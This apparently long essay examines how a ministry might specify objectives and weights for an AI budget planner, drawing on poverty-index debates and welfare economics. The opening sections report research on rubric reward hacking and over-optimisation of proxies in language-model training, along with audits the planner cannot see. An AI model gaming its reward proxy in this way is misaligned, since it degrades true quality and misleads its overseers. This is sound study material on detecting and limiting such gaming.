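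On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for faults it should avoid. They think this imbalance is a plausible cause of the declines but haven't proved it. A better judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality compared with a weaker one, but it couldn't make up for what the rubric omitted.

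The rise and fall in the district example also appears in real training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked a model's progress with a stronger judge that was not used in training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. Leo Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 with rewards learned from preferences, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also discusses their result. In *MetaRubric* (2026), training reward also rose while the scores from a panel of stronger judges fell.

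Optimising a bad proxy doesn't always do harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that was rewarded for surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Its proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed close to zero, so the effort was wasted but the model's legal reasoning didn't get worse.

Almost all the quality scores in these rubric experiments come from other models, which may miss some of the same flaws the trained model misses. The experiments also concern written answers, where added content takes time to read and can introduce errors. They make the rise and fall more credible, but a ministry can't use them to work out how close its district is to the turning point.

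### Revising the objective at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let the ministry inspect the district regularly and either change the proxy or turn the planner off. This doesn't help if the planner can waste resources, because it could destroy a lot of safety for a small gain in health before the first inspection. The only safe choice would then be never to start it.

If the planner is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this allows it to raise one in the proxy, the ministry should name the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Theorem 3 guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any gain on this proxy also increases true utility.

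In the third row of the table, health and schooling are at 7, with a sensitivity of 0.07 each, and safety and friendship are at 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5 each. If the ministry switches the proxy to safety and friendship, the planner can bring all four to 5 and raise utility from 16 to 20. But if the ministry doesn't intervene at that point, the planner keeps going until health and schooling are at 0 and utility is back at 14.14. The guarantee holds only if the ministry inspects often enough to keep up with the planner's changes.

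The ministry also has to see all four attributes at each inspection and know how much people value them. In the model, it leaves some out because it can't describe everything to the planner. But a ministry that relied on the global MPI's surveys would have hardly any data on violence, so it wouldn't know when to switch. Its inspections might also be years apart, because new surveys are infrequent. A partial solution is to limit how much of the budget the planner can move between surveys.

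Experiments with language models suggest that revision helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small model against a learned proxy, collected simulated human preferences about its new answers, retrained the proxy and repeated the cycle four times. Over-optimisation fell, but for most methods it levelled off after about three rounds, and a little remained after the fourth. Keeping the preference data from every earlier round helped a great deal.

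*RARE* (2026) provides a cleaner test of a single revision. It split training into two runs from the same starting point, one using the old rubric for video scripts and the other a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts on fixed measures of quality in all three comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues also found that over-optimised models often failed to recover with further training, and that restarting from the original model was more reliable. A ministry can reinstall its original planner, but doing so won't reopen a closed market or return displaced families to their district.

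### Holding the other dimensions still

The ministry could instead forbid the planner to change anything the proxy doesn't mention. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the example, the planner would stop at the second row of the table, with a utility of 19.66 out of a possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the ministry can reach the full 20 by combining this rule with regular revision. At each inspection, it revises the proxy to mention only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. The proof assumes that returns never increase (U is concave and C is convex).

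Setting a minimum for each attribute is better than fixing its level, because the ministry has no reason to stop safety from improving. The ministry also doesn't need to decide how much safety is worth compared with health, only to rule out plans that reduce safety. It should set a separate minimum for each neighbourhood or group, since a steady average could hide a loss for the people least able to complain.

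Even so, someone has to predict and measure safety to enforce the floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. Researchers have proposed limiting how much an AI system changes the world overall, which doesn't require listing the attributes. But building a clinic is also a large change, so a general limit would block many of the things the ministry wants.

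Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the jobs, a cruder option that needs less measurement. The employer gives one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and gives the others to someone else. The ministry could let the planner choose sites for wells and clinics while officials with their own budget remain responsible for markets and policing. The planner then can't move money out of safety, although it can still put a well beside a dangerous road.

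### Auditing with indicators the planner doesn't see

A ministry can also measure some things without putting them in the objective or showing them to the planner. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge this way. With only the training score, they would have seen steady progress and missed the decline.

Such an audit can be much cheaper than adding a dimension to the index, because it can use a separate sample of households. A few hundred private interviews about safety each year might be enough to show whether the district as a whole is getting more dangerous.

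Hiding the indicators from the planner might also seem to improve its behaviour, just as students revise the whole syllabus when they don't know what the exam will cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham's 1830 proposals for civil service tests. They note that Bevan and Hood suggested more randomness in assessing English hospitals after managers gamed the published targets.

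Ederer and colleagues modelled a worker who doesn't know which of two tasks the employer will reward more. A sufficiently risk-averse worker hedges by doing some of both. A planner that maximises its expected score isn't risk-averse, so it has no reason to hedge. If it expects the ministry to score it on safety with probability one in ten and on health otherwise, it acts as if safety had a weight of one tenth, which the ministry could have set openly.

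Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. On science questions, their largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropping, 18.0 points with 30% dropped, and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. Random dropping reduced the decline, but it couldn't add a quality that the rubric had never included.

A withheld indicator is therefore useful mainly for detecting harm, and it can detect only harms that leave some trace in data the ministry could collect. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that an additional monitor would catch from those that no available signal can reveal. Violence on the road is probably in the first group, but violence at home may be in the second if victims can't speak safely even to an interviewer.

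An audit also loses its independence as the ministry acts on it. If the ministry keeps rejecting plans that do badly on safety and the planner learns from the rejections, safety gradually becomes part of the planner's objective. That may be good for safety, but the ministry then needs a new indicator for whatever the planner might degrade next.

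## What the weights mean and where they could come from

If the ministry does put safety into the planner's objective, it then has to choose weights that set how much safety counts compared with health, schooling and everything else on the list. Weights have meaning mainly in relation to each other. The ratio between two weights works as an exchange rate, because it fixes how much of one thing the planner will give up to get more of another.

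In the global MPI, child mortality has a weight of 1/6 and each living-standard indicator has a weight of 1/18. Among households that stay poor, one child-mortality deprivation therefore counts for exactly as much as three living-standard deprivations. If the costs were the same, a planner that minimised the index would prevent a child's death rather than replace two dirt floors, but it would replace four dirt floors rather than prevent the death. (The rate is different for a household that crosses the poverty cutoff.)

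### The exchange between Ravallion and Alkire

Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, objected to this exchange rate as soon as the MPI came out in July 2010. Ravallion (2010), in *Guest Blog*, asked how a child's death could be equivalent to a dirt floor, a wood fire and the lack of basic assets such as a radio, a telephone or a bike. He compared the MPI with the World Bank's "$1 a day" poverty measure, which adds up what a household consumes at market prices. Economic theory supports using prices as weights under certain conditions, but it provides no weights for an index like the MPI, which in his view was adding up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. Ravallion accepted that governments sometimes have to make such judgements, but he wanted them to do so openly, for a particular country and policy, rather than leave them implicit in an index.

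Alkire replied the next day, also on Green's Oxfam blog. She said the weights weren't buried, since anyone could see that each dimension got a third and could recalculate the index with different weights. She argued that prices have problems too, and that illness and illiteracy may not have a price, but giving these a weight of zero would be wrong. Like Sen, she argued that policymakers trade these things off anyway, so it is better to have weights that people can criticise. She said expert opinion supported weighting the three dimensions equally, but accepted that the MPI's weights still needed robustness tests.

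Alkire is right that someone has to choose weights, since any planner with a budget makes trade-offs. But Ravallion has the better argument about where to choose them. The MPI uses the same weights for more than 100 countries so that researchers can compare those countries. A ministry writing an objective for one district doesn't need that comparison, so it has no reason to adopt weights chosen for that purpose. Alkire would probably agree, since she encouraged countries to develop national measures with weights that fit their circumstances.

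### The price of a year of life

Published weights don't always reveal the exchange rate between two dimensions of an index. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, show that this rate depends on the ratio of the two weights, how steeply the index's scales rise with each dimension, and how much of each a person or country already has. The Human Development Index (HDI) gives equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income, but this doesn't necessarily mean it treats them as equally important.

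Since 2010 the HDI has multiplied its three components together and taken the cube root. It also uses the logarithm of income. The extra income per person that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy, with the index unchanged, is then approximately

Y × ln(Y/Y₀) / (L − L₀)

Here Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are the levels at which the two scales start. The weights cancel out because they are equal. Suppose the scales start at $163 and 20 years. Under the index, a year of life is then worth about $0.50 in a country with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, and about $3,700 in a country with an income of $40,000 and a life expectancy of 80. The first value is tiny because income in that country is barely above the bottom of its scale, where a small rise in income raises the index a great deal.

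Real countries differed even more. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Ravallion calculated that the index's implied value for a year of life was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The value was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. UNDP had sensibly switched to multiplication to stop the index from treating its three components as perfect substitutes, but the switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

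Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new Human Development Index (HDI) valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. A planner that maximised the HDI in a very poor country would therefore have a strong reason to favour schools over clinics. Nobody at UNDP seems to have intended this.

Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the HDI at UNDP, replied that these trade-offs weren't relevant to the index and that it was incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez also thought the old index was deficient for assuming constant trade-offs. A better version of the defence, which Ravallion discusses in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), is that the HDI is not a complete measure of welfare and no government is likely to maximise it alone. That is reasonable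 for an index that people only read, but a planner with the HDI as its objective would maximise it. In Zimbabwe, it would accept a policy that shortened life expectancy by a year and raised income by 52 cents per person.

The MPI doesn't have this particular problem, because it adds up deprivations instead of levels of achievement. For households that stay poor, its exchange rates are the same in every country, so people can calculate them by dividing one weight by another and argue about them.

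### Robust rankings and robust decisions

The exact weights would matter less if every reasonable set led to the same conclusions. Ravallion describes a test in which Alkire and others gave one MPI dimension half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The correlations between versions of the index were above 0.95, and the researchers concluded that the index was quite robust to the choice of weights.

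This is good evidence about comparisons between countries, but different weights can still lead a planner to different choices, as M0 and the squared count did. Suppose two programmes cost the same and affect only people who stay poor. Programme P removes 100 child-health deprivations, and programme Q removes 250 flooring deprivations. The table shows the weighted number of deprivations each programme removes. The second set of weights gives a quarter to health, a quarter to education and half to living standards, so each health indicator gets 1/8 and each living-standard indicator gets 1/12.

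| Programme | MPI weights | Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| P: 100 child-health deprivations | 100 × 1/6 = 16.7 | 100 × 1/8 = 12.5 |
| Q: 250 flooring deprivations | 250 × 1/18 = 13.9 | 250 × 1/12 = 20.8 |

The planner chooses P with the MPI's weights and Q with the other set, even though weights like the second set passed the robustness test. A smaller change can also switch the choice. If the ministry keeps education's weight at a third and moves about three percentage points from health to living standards, the programmes tie, and any further shift in that direction sends the whole budget to Q.

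Rankings of countries depend less on the weights than rankings of a planner's options do, because deprivations tend to go together. Countries where many people have dirt floors also tend to have high child mortality, so they rank low under almost any weights. A planner's options don't usually have this pattern. A flooring programme, for example, changes floors and leaves most other things as they were.

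The World Bank rates the policies and institutions of the poor countries it lends to, and it allocates money using an index of these ratings that puts extra weight on governance. This index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but the allocation formula magnifies small differences. A 1% higher score brings about 5% more money per person. Ravallion estimated that the extra weight on governance raised allocations by at least 20% for 16 of the 77 countries and lowered them by at least 20% for another 15.

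The ministry should therefore run the planner with several sets of weights and see which projects change. This may show that people don't need to agree on an exact figure. P is better than Q as long as one child-health deprivation counts for more than 2.5 flooring deprivations, so a resident who would say three and one who would say 50 can approve the same programme.

### The possible sources of weights

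Decancq and Lugo distinguish eight approaches to setting weights and group them by whether the weights come from data about how people live, from someone's values, or from both.

| Class | Approach | What determines the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Frequency | How common each deprivation is |
| Data-driven | Statistical | How strongly the indicators correlate |
| Data-driven | Most favourable | Whatever makes each person or country score best |
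| Normative | Equal or arbitrary | The analyst's decision |
| Normative | Expert opinion | Specialists' judgements |
| Normative | Price-based | Market prices, or estimates of what prices should be |
| Hybrid | Self-stated | People's answers about what matters to them |
| Hybrid | Hedonic | How people's circumstances relate to their reported satisfaction |

Data-driven weights face a problem that philosophers trace to David Hume, who argued that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. A survey can show that households with better floors tend to have better toilets, but not how much either matters. Normative weights avoid this problem, but they are paternalistic, because some people will have their lives judged by values they don't share.

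Equal weights still involve a judgment, because they depend on how the indicators are grouped. The MPI gives equal weight to its three dimensions, which makes a child-mortality deprivation count three times as much as a dirt floor. If it gave equal weight to its ten indicators instead, the two would count the same. Equal weights also tend to stay in place. The HDI's designers chose them in 1990, and Ravallion noted 20 years later that no public debate had changed them.

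Experts can at least explain and defend their numbers. GiveWell, which compares charities by cost-effectiveness, has to decide how much preventing a two-year-old's death is worth relative to doubling an extremely poor household's income. It describes setting these moral weights as uncomfortable and challenging. A ministry would find it no easier, but people are more likely to examine a number properly if it makes them uncomfortable than if it follows from a formula.

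Market prices work best as weights for things that people buy and sell. They reflect how much people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. Many of the things the ministry cares about have no market. Economists can estimate prices for those, but the estimates need to be justified like any other weights.

Ravallion and James Foster debated the choice in Washington in February 2011, according to *Is Poverty Measurement More Like a Routine Checkup or Battlefield Triage?* (2011), a post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Ravallion asked the audience whether they would want a doctor to summarise all their test results in a single number. Foster answered that medical staff do something like this in triage, when they decide which patients to treat first. A planner with a limited budget faces the same kind of decision. But the post points out that triage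 has an agreed aim, to save as many lives as possible, which determines how much each symptom counts. The ministry has no such aim from which to derive its weights.

The post suggests following children to adulthood, estimating how much each early deprivation reduces their chance of escaping poverty, and using the estimates as weights. These weights would have a clear meaning, and new data could show that they were wrong. But an old woman's illness would count only if it affected a child's prospects, and health and schooling would count only as ways of escaping poverty as an adult. If the ministry accepted that aim, it could tell the planner to maximise the number of children who escape poverty, and wouldn't need an index.

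Hedonic weights use reported satisfaction in a similar way. Ravallion and Michael Lokshin found that income strongly predicted how well off Russians felt, and that health, education, employment and expectations about the future also mattered. Adaptive preferences are a problem here too, since health gets a low weight if people who have been ill for years no longer report much dissatisfaction.

If the ministry asks residents directly which trade-offs they would accept, it can defend the resulting weights to them, which is a large advantage. Residents' answers will still differ, and the ministry has to decide how to handle the differences.

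### Why the data shouldn't set the weights

Researchers who prefer data-driven weights see them as less arbitrary. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) criticizes weights that come purely from the opinions of researchers or survey respondents as arbitrary. But *Endogenous Weights and Multidimensional Poverty* (Dutta, Nogales and Yalonetzky, 2021) proves that a broad class of data-driven weights can violate two basic requirements of a poverty measure.

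Monotonicity requires that measured poverty not fall when a poor person suffers a further deprivation and nothing else changes. To see how this fails, suppose there are five households and two indicators, and every deprivation counts. Three households lack clean water and one lacks schooling. Each deprivation is weighted in proportion to the share of households without it, so rarer deprivations get higher weights. Those shares are 0.4 for water and 0.8 for schooling, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and the index is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.333.

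Now a fourth household, the one that lacks schooling, loses its clean water too. The share of households lacking schooling is still 0.2, and the share lacking clean water rises to 0.8. The weights become 0.8 for schooling and 0.2 for water, so the index is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The index has fallen although one household is worse off and none is better off, so a planner with this objective could improve its score by cutting off a household's water.

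The cause is what Dutta and colleagues call a measurement externality. When one person's situation changes, the weights change, and so do the scores of people whose lives haven't changed. These side effects can outweigh the original change, but they don't occur with fixed weights.

The other requirement, subgroup consistency, says that if poverty rises in one region and stays the same in the others, national poverty must also rise. Data-driven weights can violate this too. A planner working region by region could then reduce poverty in one region while the national index got worse.

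Dutta and colleagues tested this with household surveys from Ecuador and Uganda. They took people who weren't deprived in nutrition and recorded more and more of them as deprived. With the MPI's fixed weights, measured poverty rose at every step. With frequency weights and with weights from principal component analysis, which is based on correlations, it eventually began to fall, after they had changed the records of about 35% to 40% of these people in Ecuador and 50% to 70% in Uganda. Real populations rarely change that much between surveys, but a planner searches for whatever lowers the index, and its own projects change the data that set the weights.

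The weights were also hard to defend. In Ecuador, the correlation-based method gave child mortality a weight of 0.045 and a lack of assets 0.145, so a lack of assets counted about three times as much as a child's death. Child mortality got the lower weight because it correlated only weakly with the other deprivations. In Uganda, the frequency method gave cooking fuel a weight of 0.001 because almost everyone lacked clean fuel. Ravallion points out that correlation-based weights make sense only if all the indicators are proxies for the same unobserved variable, but health and housing measure different things.

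The ministry could calculate such weights once and then freeze them, as researchers have done in Vietnam. This restores both properties, but the ministry still has to choose which data to use, and Dutta and colleagues think that choice is almost as arbitrary as choosing the weights. Freezing the weights also doesn't make 0.045 a sensible weight for a child's death.

### What Mexico's ranking implied

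A ministry could also look for its weights in past government policies. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) works out which values would explain how PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997, ranked households for cash transfers.

We can't infer how much weight officials give each household from their ranking alone. If officials put household A ahead of household B, they may care more about A, or they may expect A to benefit more. Suppose the transfer does three units of good for A and two for B. Officials who cared equally about both would put A first, and so would officials who gave A only 70% of B's weight, since 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is still more than 2.

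Björkegren and colleagues therefore began by estimating how much different households benefited. They could do this because PROGRESA started in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and did not reach another 186 until 2000. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days among young children, with little effect on school attendance. Indigenous households gained more than others, especially in consumption. The main estimates come from ordinary regression. Causal forests, a machine-learning method for finding who benefits most, gave similar results.

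They then assumed that the value of giving household i the transfer was

ωᵢ × (α + β₁Δ₁ᵢ + β₂Δ₂ᵢ + β₃Δ₃ᵢ)

The Δs are the predicted effects on the household's consumption, child sickness and missed school days, and the βs are the weights on those effects. α is the value of the transfer regardless of its effects, and ωᵢ is the household's welfare weight, which can depend on its income, its size, and whether its head is indigenous, older or educated. The estimated values are those that make the actual order of 7,767 households most likely under a statistical model of rankings.

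Indigenous households ranked 60.6 log points higher than others with similar characteristics. But after accounting for their larger benefits, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implied a welfare weight for Indigenous households that was 17.4 log points lower, or about 16% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 20% lower). The ranking also implied about half as much weight for households whose head had finished middle school, and about 12% less weight for each doubling of income.

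The finding about indigenous households is less certain than the interval suggests. The estimated weight becomes positive if consumption enters the model directly instead of as a logarithm, or if the model uses only eligibility instead of the full ranking. In both cases, the weight is still much smaller than the ranking alone suggests. So the study gives good evidence that the ranking exaggerates how far PROGRESA favoured indigenous households, and weaker evidence that the programme valued them less than other households.

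The method also needs some characteristics that affect how much households benefit but that officials don't care about in themselves. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did care about some of these, or used them as signs of need, that concern would show up in the model as concern for something else.

In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues asked about 420 Mexican residents which households should have priority and how much different outcomes mattered. The median respondent gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and gave children's health more weight than the ranking implied. The model predicts that ranking households by the residents' values would have raised average consumption by about 1.4% and slightly reduced the average number of sick days and missed school days. These gains are small,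 and the respondents answered more than 20 years after the programme began.

The choice of outcomes mattered more. A ranking designed only to improve school attendance would have put richer households first, because their children's attendance responded more to the money. Someone who told a planner to use an anti-poverty budget to keep children in school might be surprised to see richer households receive it first.

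### Whether past policy should teach a planner its values

Learning weights from past decisions has some appeal. Governments have made thousands of trade-offs between health, schooling and income, often under political pressure from the people affected. A planner could infer its weights from those trade-offs without anyone having to put a price on a child's life.

But in PROGRESA's case, no official seems to have chosen the weights the model recovered. The programme's staff classified households as poor or not by income, then used a statistical formula to predict that classification from things like housing and occupation. They couldn't have known how much each group would benefit, because the programme hadn't started. The lower weight on indigenous households may therefore reflect what officials didn't know rather than what they valued. A planner that knows how much each group would benefit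 and still copies the weight would be deliberately discounting indigenous households.

The planner would also have to decide which policy to copy. When the government expanded the programme in 2003, it changed the scoring formula, and the implied weight on indigenous households went from 17 log points below the weight on other households to 6 above it. Mexico's values probably did not change that much in four years.

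The weights on outcomes are even easier to misread. The model attributes less than 1% of the programme's value to its effects on health and schooling, although policy documents emphasised both. Families choose how to spend the money, so β measures how much more weight the policy puts on these outcomes than parents do. A value near zero means that the policy left these decisions to parents, not that officials thought health and schooling worthless. A planner that read β as the full weight on children's health would give their health almost no weight.

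Past policy is much more useful for checking weights than for setting them. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight propose "value audits" of policies before governments adopt them, and suggest that civil society groups could run them without waiting for permission. A ministry could audit its planner in the same way, by working out which weights would explain the planner's proposed ranking of households and asking whether officials would defend those weights in public. The estimates of who benefits should come from a separate pilot study, because auditors who used the planner's own predictions would mostly recover the weights the ministry had given it, and would miss any group whose needs the planner had misjudged.

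The ministry could then compare the result with what residents want, as Björkegren and colleagues did, though residents may not provide a clear standard. In the Mexican survey, the estimated weight on income was too imprecise to show whether the median respondent wanted extra priority for poorer households.

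## One common yardstick or each person's own priorities

Even a precise median would suit only the residents near the middle. Some people would give up a lot of income for better health, and others would do the reverse. The ministry can judge everyone's life by one common set of weights or by each person's own priorities. Using people's own priorities conflicts with a principle that hardly anyone questions, although it sounds more respectful.

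### Two principles and a cycle

That principle is dominance, which holds that anyone who has more of every dimension than somebody else is better off. Sen thought that dominance could take us "quite a distance" before people agreed on any weights. If one woman is healthier, better educated and better housed than another, the weight given to each of these seems not to matter.

The conflicting principle is respect for preferences. If a person's own priorities lead her to prefer one life to another, the planner should count her as better off in the life she prefers. *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) defines preferences as people's well-informed and well-considered ideas about a good life, which may differ from what they choose in practice. The principle is modest because it applies only to comparisons between different situations of the same person.

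Suppose two residents differ only in health (h), income (y) and priorities. Person 1 cares more about health and values a situation at 3h + y. Person 2 cares more about income and values it at h + 3y. These numbers show how each person ranks their own possible lives, and can't by themselves show who is better off. Writing each situation as (health, income), the two principles imply that:

1. Person 1 is better off at (8, 2) than at (3, 9), because person 1 values them at 26 and 18.
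2. Person 1 at (3, 9) is better off than person 2 at (2, 8), by dominance.
3. Person 2 is better off at (2, 8) than at (9, 3), because person 2 values them at 26 and 18.
4. Person 2 at (9, 3) is better off than person 1 at (8, 2), by dominance.

The chain implies that person 1 at (8, 2) is better off than person 1 at (8, 2), which is a contradiction. Suppose the planner has to help whichever resident is worse off, with person 1 at (8, 2) and person 2 at (9, 3). Step 4 implies that it should help person 1, but steps 1 to 3 together imply that it should help person 2.

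The priorities don't have to differ this much. If person 1 values 1.1h + y and person 2 values h + 1.1y, the same cycle appears with (50, 10), (11, 51), (10, 50) and (51, 11).

Allan Gibbard pointed out the conflict in a 1979 paper on Rawls's primary goods. Sen had hoped to limit such problems with an "intersection approach", which makes only the comparisons that every reasonable set of weights supports. *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (Brun and Tungodden 2004) showed that this doesn't solve the problem, because all weights support the dominance comparisons in steps 2 and 4. *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu 2007) found the same conflict when people's evaluations, or their communities' norms, get only minimal respect. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006) proved that if dominance covers every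 possible situation, it is consistent with respect for preferences only when everyone ranks all situations the same way.

Fleurbaey also proved a version of this result for sets of options, so the planner can't avoid the problem by counting capabilities instead of functionings. Someone with more options of every kind may still prefer a smaller set that contains more of what she cares about.

### Redistribution in a circle

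Decancq and colleagues describe a related conflict over redistribution. One rule approves any transfer from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. The other approves any change that everybody prefers. The table applies both rules to the same two residents, assuming the planner can shift health between them by moving medical care.

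| Plan | Person 1 | Person 2 | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 1) | (10, 4) | 22 | 22 |
| B | (8, 2) | (9, 3) | 26 | 18 |
| C | (5, 12) | (1, 6) | 27 | 19 |
| D | (3, 12) | (3, 6) | 21 | 21 |

B improves on A, because it moves one unit of each good from person 2 to person 1, who has less of both. Both residents prefer C to B. D improves on C, because it moves two units of health from person 1 to person 2. Both residents prefer A to D. A planner that followed both rules could therefore switch from A to B to C to D and back to A forever, counting each switch as an improvement.

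### A common index

The ministry can keep dominance and give up respect for preferences by scoring everyone's situation with the same formula, as the global MPI does. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, note that only measures that ignore preferences can keep dominance in full.

There is a good case for a common yardstick, because officials can check it without knowing what anyone wants, and residents can see that the planner treats people in the same circumstances alike. A person can't get more help by claiming unusual needs, and doesn't get less for having learned to expect little. Rawls, whose theory needed an index of primary goods, called constructing it "a moral and practical problem" about how people with opposed ideas of the good life should share resources. He didn't think of the index as a scientific measure of well-being.

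But a planner that maximises a common index can make everyone worse off by their own priorities. Suppose the index is h + y, person 1 is at (8, 2) and person 2 is at (2, 8). Moving them to (3, 9) and (9, 3) respectively raises the total from 20 to 24, but each person's valuation of their own situation falls from 26 to 18. Different weights could correct the index's ranking of one person's move, but not both. An index that ranked each person's situations as that person does would have to contain the original cycle.

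### Equivalent income

Equivalent income respects preferences but does not satisfy dominance. The ministry first picks a reference level for everything except income, such as normal health. A person's equivalent income is the income at which she would find life at those reference levels just as good as her present life. It equals her actual income minus the most she would pay to reach the reference levels.

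Decancq and colleagues illustrate equivalent income with two people, Ann and Bob. Ann has $3,000 a year and would pay $1,800 of it for normal health, so her equivalent income is $1,200. Bob has $2,400 and is in worse health, but he cares less about it and would pay only $600, so his equivalent income is $1,800. He counts as better off than Ann, although she is richer and healthier, because her illness keeps her from more of what she wants in life.

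The cycle disappears too. The table gives equivalent incomes for its four situations, using two different reference levels of health.

| Situation | Reference health of 5 | Reference health of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 at (8, 2) | 11 | 20 |
| Person 1 at (3, 9) | 3 | 12 |
| Person 2 at (2, 8) | 7 | 8 |
| Person 2 at (9, 3) | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Each column gives a consistent ranking, but the two rankings differ. Person 1 at (3, 9) is worse off than person 2 at (2, 8) if the reference is 5, but better off if it is 2. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson objected that the choice of reference is arbitrary, and the method lost popularity partly for this reason.

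Decancq and colleagues reply that the ministry should pick a reference level at which differences in priorities shouldn't affect who counts as worse off. Normal health is such a level, because if Ann and Bob were both well, Ann would have no claim on Bob's money just because she would mind being ill more than he would. This seems right for health, but other dimensions are harder. People disagree about how many hours they would ideally work, so each person might need a separate reference level. Some dimensions have no natural upper limit, and Decancq and colleagues admit that using the median for these is rather ad hoc.

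Judging by equivalent income also rules out some transfers that look fair. In the redistribution example, with a reference health of 5, plan A gives person 1 an equivalent income of 7 and person 2 about 5.7. Moving to plan B takes from person 2, who has more of both goods but is worse off by this measure.

### The fairness approach

Equivalent income is one case of what Fleurbaey calls the fairness approach, which applies dominance only to a "thin" set of situations. The set is like a path. Of any two situations on it, one has at least as much of everything as the other, so people with different priorities agree on their order. For someone whose situation isn't on the path, the planner finds the one on the path that that person would consider exactly as good as their own. The planner then compares people by these equivalent situations.

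The path for equivalent income keeps health at the reference level while income rises. Another path raises health and income together, through (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Person 1 finds (8, 2) as good as (6.5, 6.5), and person 2 finds (2, 8) as good as (6.5, 6.5). Each of them finds the other situation in their half of the cycle as good as (4.5, 4.5). Steps 2 and 4 no longer follow, because those situations aren't on the path.

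Some philosophers thought an index must either impose a single idea of the good life or compare how much welfare people get. Fleurbaey proved them right for comparisons that use only the utility each person gets from their present situation. The fairness approach also uses how people rank that situation against other situations, such as having an equal share of everything.

Suppose person 1 is at (8, 2) and person 2 is at (9, 3), so an equal share would be (8.5, 2.5). Person 1 values the equal share at 28 and their present position at 26, while person 2 values them at 16 and 18. By their own priorities, person 1 therefore has less than an equal share and person 2 has more. Under a path through the equal share, person 1 is the worse off of the two, whereas under the path through (1, 1), person 2 is. The choice of path still matters, but the ministry can defend it with a principle that residents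 can debate, such as a right to an equal share.

Adler and Decancq mention a version that runs the path through the poverty threshold for each dimension, which would suit a ministry that has already set deprivation cutoffs. If the cutoffs are 5 for both health and income, person 1 has one deprivation at either (8, 2) or (3, 9), so an equally weighted count treats the two situations alike. But person 1 considers (8, 2) as good as 6.5 of each, which is above the cutoffs, and (3, 9) as good as 4.5 of each, which is below them, so under this method person 1 is poor only at (3, 9). Among the methods that respect preferences, this one requires the fewest new decisions from the ministry, though it still requires information about people's priorities.

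### Leaving some people unranked

The ministry could also decline to say which of two people is better off. But to avoid the cycle, it would have to decline even in some cases where one person has more of everything, such as step 2.

One consistent rule is to calculate equivalent income at each reference level that officials could defend, and to rank two people only if every level puts them in the same order. With references of 5 and 2, person 1 at (8, 2) is better off than person 2 in either of person 2's situations, but person 1 at (3, 9) can't be ranked against person 2 in either. Decancq and colleagues describe a similar rule for people who are unsure of their own preferences. It gives each person a lowest and a highest plausible equivalent income, and ranks Ann above Bob only if her lowest figure is above his highest.

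This is more honest than inventing a ranking, but a planner with one hospital bed and two patients still has to choose between them.

### When people have learned to want less

The main argument against relying on what people say they want is that their preferences may be adaptive. The strength of this argument depends on whether people's satisfaction or their priorities have adapted. Decancq and colleagues cite research showing that people who lose a limb may return to a good level of satisfaction but still be strongly averse to disability. People in countries with more HIV don't systematically report lower life satisfaction, although they would prefer not to have HIV. In these cases equivalent income still reflects the loss, because people would pay a lot to be healthy. A planner that used satisfaction scores would miss it. Such a planner might also send money to the rich man in one of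 Sen's stories who is miserable because nobody likes his poems.

Equivalent income fails when people's priorities adapt to their circumstances. If Ann gives up hope of recovering and comes to care less about her health, the amount she would pay for normal health might drop from $1,800 to $300. Her equivalent income would then rise from $1,200 to $2,700, even though her health and actual income hadn't changed. She would rank above Bob, and the planner would help him first.

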